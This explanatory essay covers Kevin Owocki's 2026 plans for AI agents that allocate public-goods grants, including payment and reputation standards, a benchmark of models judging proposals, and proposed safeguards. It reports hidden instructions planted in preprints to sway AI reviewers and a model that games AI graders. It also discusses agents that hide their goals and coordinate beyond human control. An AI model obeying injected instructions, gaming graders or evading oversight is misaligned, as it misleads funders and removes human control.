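Owockibot used x402, a payment standard co-created by Nemil Dalal of Coinbase, who discusses it in The Cognitive Revolution's *402 Payment Required*. It uses 402, an old web status code for "payment required" that websites had hardly used. When an agent asks a server for data or a service, the server replies with the code and a price. The agent sends a second request with a signed payment attached and receives what it asked for. It needs no account or card with the seller. According to Kryll, such a payment on Base often costs less than a tenth of a cent, so an agent can sensibly buy a single answer for a few cents. But x402 only establishes that the holder of the key authorised the payment, so a payment signed by a thief with Owockibot's key would also have been valid.

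Before paying a stranger's agent, one would also like to know whether it does good work. Owocki hoped that ERC-8004 would let DAOs choose agents by "verifiable performance data" instead of marketing claims. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed this standard for Ethereum in August 2025. It consists of three public registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file with its description, contact points and wallets.
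- The reputation registry holds clients' feedback, which in the 2025 drafts is a score from 0 to 100 with optional evidence.
- The validation registry is for independent checks, such as having somebody else run the same job again.

The standard does not handle payments, but a client can attach proof of an x402 payment to a review. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, acknowledges that fake reviewers can still inflate an agent's reputation and that registration cannot guarantee that an agent has the abilities it advertises.

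The registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026, and the first measurements give little support to Owocki's hope. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (2026), OB-David examined Ethereum's records up to 9 June. About 95% of the roughly 34,000 registered agents had no feedback from any client, roughly 40% belonged to owners with more than 250 agents each, and agents rarely reviewed one another. A funder could therefore have learned little from the Ethereum registry. The figures do not measure how much agents work, because activity is higher on Base, as OB-David acknowledged in the discussion, and much of what agents do is not recorded on a blockchain.

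The feedback that exists is also weak evidence. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a finding that more than 98% of reviews on Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. One perfect score was enough to lift the median rated agent on each network above 90. OB-David's figures help explain why, since about nine in ten rated agents had feedback from only one client. If that client gave 84, a single fake score of 100 raises the average to 92.

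Requiring proof of payment would give only limited protection against fake reviews, because the same person may own both the paying and receiving accounts. At Kryll's figure for fees, someone could pay their own agent 100 times for about ten cents, plus the cost of posting the reviews, and keep the money they transferred. This is another form of the Sybil attack on quadratic funding. Independent validation would be harder to fake, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found no validation registry operating on the main networks it studied.

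Even an honest record covers only what clients could judge. Workers Owockibot had paid promptly could have given it top marks the day before the leak, because they couldn't see how it stored its keys. A record may also describe an agent that has since been replaced. The owner can sell an ERC-8004 identity like any other token, or keep it and put a different model behind it, and the old scores stay attached. A reputation record is most useful for narrow, repeated jobs whose results the client can check, and least useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with a much larger sum than it has handled before.

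### Roles and audits

On 9 February, the day of Cryptopolitan's report, Owocki's Greenpill Podcast (2026) released a conversation with the developers Austin Griffith and Zak Cole about running agents. Griffith had a similar experiment called CLAWD, an agent with a token. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* credits CLAWD with drawing attention back to AI projects on Base. The episode's chapters cover private-key "nightmares", emergency stops, agents that launch tokens by accident, and treating agents like junior developers. Owocki wrote in his March essay that agents need defined roles, audits and social contracts instead of unconstrained autonomy.

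Giving each agent a defined role limits the damage it can do. An agent that writes code or talks to strangers doesn't need the treasury key, and one that prepares payments doesn't need permission to publish. The episode also discusses adversarial agents, which look for faults in other agents' work. One might have caught Owockibot's keys before they leaked, although two agents built on the same model may miss the same things. An ordinary program that scans for keys is a useful second check, because an Ethereum key usually appears as 64 characters in a fixed format. The program would wrongly flag some other codes of the same length, which a person could clear.

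The social contracts concern the people around an agent more than the agent itself. The episode's chapters on tokens cover covenants for agent-run projects, vesting (releasing tokens to insiders gradually) and never selling. Clear commitments like these would have helped Owockibot's token holders. A blockchain program can enforce a vesting schedule by locking the tokens until a given date, and anyone can verify the lock. A promise to keep developing the bot after a failure, however, depends on the team to keep it.

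## Owocki's 2026 case for AI allocators and the limits he would set

Owocki published his fullest argument for AI allocators on 5 March 2026, about a month after Owockibot leaked its keys. *AI Agents and Public Goods* starts from the claim that public-goods funding is an information problem. Funders have to find out which projects deserve money, how much impact each has had and who contributed to it. He argues that this takes more reading than people can manage, but that AI agents can do it. In his forecast for 2027 and 2028, agents search for underfunded projects, several competing models score them against criteria the community has chosen, and people spot-check the scores. Agents also handle routine evaluation and track whether funded teams reach their milestones, while humans handle edge cases, appeals and strategy.

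Owocki calls the style of governance suited to AI allocators "constraint-first". DAO members vote on values, risk limits, and the agents' permissions and liability rather than on each grant, and the agents act within those bounds. For example, a DAO could require that a third of its budget go to security and cap each project at $20,000, then let the agents decide the individual grants.

Most funders would agree that they have too much to read. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes funders who receive 5, 25 or even more than 100 proposals for every award. In an essay dated 6 March, Owocki (2026) argued that agents also need something dependable to read, and that open, structured reference works matter more to them than computing power or capital. He gave Gitcoin's website, which documents 78 funding mechanisms, as an example. He wants agents to write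 to such collections as well as read them. That would help keep the collections current, but an applicant's agent could also polish its own project's entry before a funder's agent looked it up.

### Facts and values

More information cannot settle what a funder ought to care about. Four weeks later, Owocki himself called coordination "a values problem" in *Human–AI Coordination* and wrote that every allocation contains a judgment about what matters. dwddao and colleagues separate facts from values in their research agenda, with one problem on how to measure outcomes and another on whose preferences count and how to combine them.

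Owocki's two statements are compatible if missing information is the obstacle in some decisions and conflicting values are the obstacle in others. One way to gauge how much information matters is to let evaluators compare notes and see how much less they disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did something close to this in *TASTE*, while building a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement rose from 53% before the discussions to 68% afterwards, but the second figure covers only judgments in which the researchers had strong confidence, so part of the rise comes from dropping the doubtful ones.

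Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, which better information would correct. Others were about whether a technique would work. These researchers also worked in the same field and presumably wanted much the same thing from a proposal, which may not be true of a DAO's members. So Owocki's first premise holds for part of the problem, and probably a smaller part in a community with mixed aims.

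### Can models judge proposals?

The second premise, that agents can process the information people cannot, is true of reading, but judging proposals is harder. The finished TASTE test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models at general agent tasks. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but it gives no sign that models that are good at other work are also good at judging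 proposals.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. This is worrying for a grants programme because the applicants in a themed round all answer the same call.

*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on another kind of judgment, taste in experimental research. A high score would be weak evidence of skill at judging grants, because an experimenter sees each result before choosing the next step, while a funder reads a proposal once and may wait a year to learn whether it was good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees, and that the models struggled to pick out the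 key findings in research tasks. Owocki's plan is probably sounder when agents monitor milestones or check claims about finished work, where they have facts to compare, than when they choose between untried ideas. However, TASTE is an imperfect guide to Gitcoin's rounds, because many open-source projects have years of public code and users to examine.

### Five risks and their remedies

Owocki lists five ways AI funding could go wrong. His general answer is d/acc, a philosophy he adopted from Buterin. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. d/acc means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving a central authority more power. In funding, he takes this to mean favouring many competing models over one, open-source models over closed ones, and AI that helps people decide over AI that replaces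 them.

Applicants will try to game any evaluator that controls money. Owocki connects this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose a model has learned that good teams tend to publish detailed impact reports. As long as reports don't affect funding, a detailed one is some evidence of a good team. Once the model's score decides grants, every team can have a chatbot write a detailed report, and the reports no longer distinguish good teams from bad ones.

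Some researchers have already tried to influence AI reviewers. In July 2025, Nikkei reported finding 17 research preprints, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favourably. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an applicant might also gain an advantage without hidden text, by having the evaluator's model write the application. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. A team using such a model could game the evaluator unintentionally.

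Owocki proposes random spot checks by humans as a partial remedy, and he expects the contest between funders and cheats to continue. If jurors check 100 of 1,800 applications, any one application has a 94% chance of going unchecked. Open-source models also make one kind of cheating easier, because an applicant can privately run drafts through the evaluator until the score rises. A closed model would make that harder, but outsiders could not audit it.

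Honest applicants can lose out too, if their work is hard to measure. Owocki worries that agents will undervalue projects with diffuse or long-term benefits, the kind that public-goods funding exists to support. Gitcoin concedes on its Deep Funding page that a focus on code dependencies may leave education and community organising underrepresented. In March, Owocki's only remedy was that agents must share the community's values. Owocki (2026) offers a more specific remedy in *Aligned Economic Systems*. He compares the economy to an AI system that pursues a poor stand-in for its real goal. For example, a country that clears its forests, sells the timber and pays for the clean-up raises its GDP while losing real wealth. His solution is to run several funding mechanisms with different objectives, such as quadratic funding for public goods and participatory budgeting for local priorities. A project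 that one mechanism overlooks may then do well under another, although somebody still has to decide how much money each mechanism gets.

If a few models dominate allocation, their biases will affect every funder that uses them, and outsiders may find them harder to question than a committee. Owocki relies on competition and open-source software to prevent this, though he admits that markets tend towards consolidation. Competition between models helps only if they make different mistakes. Five independent evaluators that each pick the better of two projects 70% of the time will get it right 84% of the time by majority vote. If all five make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 70% of the time. Five products built on one company's model could easily be closer to 70% than to 84%.

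Owocki has no real remedy for unclear responsibility. He describes the rules as underdeveloped, and constraint-first governance would include a liability framework, but he does not say who should be liable. A DAO could hold the agent's operator responsible for payments that break the limits and the members who set the limits responsible for the rest. However, a large membership is unlikely to feel responsible for foolish grants that stay within the limits.

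The last risk Owocki lists is AI-run Sybil attacks, in which agents fabricate identities, track records and public enthusiasm. He recommends identity checks such as Proof of Humanity, a registry of verified people, or soulbound tokens, which are credentials the holder cannot transfer. These checks protect a system that counts donors, but they protect an AI allocator less, because a verified human can still submit an invented track record.

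### Swarms and safeguards

Owocki discusses limits on AI allocators in several essays dated 3 April 2026. The essays appear on preview versions of Gitcoin's website, so their wording may not be final. In *AI & Autonomous Funding*, he describes the "frontier" as working out where each type of funding decision belongs on a range from AI advice to full autonomy, but he does not place them on it. He fears that efficient allocation could remove the pluralism and community voice that make public-goods funding legitimate.

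Owocki has used AI in an advisory role himself. In August 2025, he assessed a proposed category of Gitcoin grants in *Metafunding*, using a scorecard that a language model had researched and written (Owocki, 2025). He disclosed this at the top, linked to the prompt and edited the text for accuracy. The applicants could therefore see how he had produced the assessment and argue with a named person about it.

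The other extreme is a swarm of agents that deal with one another without meaningful oversight. Around the start of 2025 Owocki wanted a thousand agents inventing funding mechanisms around the clock. By April 2026 he was warning that agents can make commitments in milliseconds, before a person could step in, and that their interactions can produce results no one designed. He compares this to flash crashes, when trading programs that each work as intended drive prices down together. In funding, two agents might each treat the other's grant to a project as a sign of quality and keep raising their own. The only explanation afterwards might be that each had reacted to the other.

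He proposes five safeguards:

- People approve consequential actions by default, while AI analyses and recommends.
- An AI system that recommends a grant explains why in terms people can assess. A language model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its score, so reviewers would also need to test whether changing the stated reasons changes the result.
- Rate limits, cooling-off periods and automatic pauses slow agents down. A pause helps only if somebody investigates before it ends.
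- Under "bounded autonomy", an agent may act alone within fixed limits, such as a spending cap per period, but may not widen its own authority or form new coalitions without human review.
- Several models with different designs, training data and objectives check one another.

Human approval by default is hard to reconcile with the March essay, in which people set the constraints and agents make the individual decisions. Bounded autonomy partly resolves the conflict, since an agent could pay small grants on its own and refer larger ones to a person. Owockibot's loss was likewise limited by how little money it held. But a cap per period limits total losses only if someone notices the problem soon. An agent that may spend $5,000 a week can misspend $65,000 in the 13 weeks between quarterly reviews, and ten such agents can misspend $650,000. The cap would have to cover all of a DAO's agents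 together and come with frequent checks.

Approval also takes time. At two minutes each, 1,800 grants would take 60 hours, and two minutes is hardly enough to understand a project. Approvers would have to rely on the AI's summary, so their consent would mean little, or do the reading themselves, which would bring back the overload that agents were meant to relieve. The most practical reading of the two essays is that people should approve the rules, the large grants and the unusual ones, and audit a random sample of the rest. That would leave small errors in place, which Owocki would have to accept to operate at scale.

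Another version of the April essay, with the same date, rules out even this compromise. In it, Owocki and Daniel Schmachtenberger write that AI should never compete with humans or cut them out as intermediaries, and that humans "must remain the decision-makers". They argue that agents which hide their real goals and learn to coordinate could become uncontrollable as a group. Yet they also describe "Coordination Games", a contest Gitcoin has been exploring in which agents play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma for real tokens. The hope is that the agents will discover ways of cooperating that people could use too. Owocki and Schmachtenberger acknowledge that every such discovery would make an uncontrolled swarm of agents more dangerous.

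### Do human–AI teams do better?

Owocki supports human involvement by claiming that humans and AI together "consistently" outperform either alone. His example is a 2005 chess tournament open to any mix of people and machines. Amateurs with ordinary computers won by combining the two well. He writes that the result has held across domains but names no other study.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known review of the evidence, contradicts him. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, the combinations on average beat humans working alone but did worse than the better of the two, human or AI. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain where the human alone was better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better, presumably because people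 overruled it at the wrong moments.

Those experiments used older AI systems, but newer work also looks at how to design a successful team. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, ask how to structure collaboration so that the team outperforms both the human and the AI. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, the computer scientist Aarti Singh recommends designing the process around how much harm different errors do. A missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, so an AI system might look for cases the radiologist may have missed. Likewise, if missing a good project is the worse mistake for a funder, it could have a model search the rejected applications for overlooked projects and leave people to decide on them.

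Allocating grants is a decision task, so Owocki cannot assume that adding a human makes it more accurate. A human may well help where models judge worse than experts, as on TASTE, but a human veto may make the results worse where models judge better. His other reason for human approval, that it brings in the community's values, is stronger and does not depend on accuracy.

### From AI as a tool to AI as the problem

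At the start of 2026, Owocki's plans still centred on Ethereum. Gitcoin's *2026 strategy* tasked him with restoring Gitcoin as the leading place where Ethereum "funds what matters". In April, *AI Job Displacement* (Owocki, 2026) called job losses from AI the most immediate socioeconomic disruption of the time. By June, he wanted Gitcoin to fund protection against AI's harms.

He explained the change in a Gitcoin (2026) forum update, *Funding What Matters in the Age of AI*, labelled as his personal view. He names four harms: the loss of skilled work, weaker independent thinking, the collapse of shared truth, and control by a few AI companies. Owocki argues that they reinforce one another, because people who lose their jobs come to depend on systems they cannot leave, and dependence makes it harder to see who controls those systems. He calls resilience to these harms a public good and proposes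 applying quadratic funding to it. In a reply, he promised to buy more GTC, Gitcoin's governance token, and invited other holders to delegate their votes to him.

The update does not discuss AI allocators, but the second harm it describes is a problem for them. If people lose the habit of judgment when AI does their thinking, the same could happen to the people who handle edge cases and appeals in Owocki's March plan. Someone who no longer reads ordinary applications will have little practice for judging a difficult one.

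Gitcoin's July update proposed a platform to help professionals who lose work to AI find jobs and mutual aid in their own cities. According to *Transition Stewards Meetings*, the notes of an advisory group Owocki picked, the strongest candidate for a main product was an AI service that matches what people need with what others nearby offer. The group discussed spending about $1.2 million over six months from an operating treasury of $6.8 million. A separate matching pool of about $10 million would stay under community control and go to public goods.

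When a forum member suggested that Gitcoin find and support local projects instead, Owocki replied that he did not want a panel of experts picking winners. He also said that quadratic funding tends to reward whoever already has an audience, which is "backwards" for finding little-known local work. AI allocators were supposed to solve this problem, but Owocki did not propose one and asked what had gone wrong when others tried.

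Owocki's proposal for who should hold power at Gitcoin also relied on people. In *TEMP CHECK*, an August forum post, he used Buterin's account of legitimacy, which holds that people accept an institution partly because they expect others to. He wanted influence to follow a "trust graph", in which voting power passes between people who trust one another, under rules anyone can inspect. His milestone was for the graph to be able to outvote him.

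By October the new project had a name, Techne, as well as a pilot and a launch date. At the end of November, the busiest recent discussion on Gitcoin's forum was about love.fund, a pilot in which participants pool commitments. Entrants in the GG24 Deep Funding contest were also still posting there. Another thread set out a decision map for Techne in 2027, including a possible spinout. The stewards had chosen December 2026 as the time to decide whether to invest more in the project or start again.
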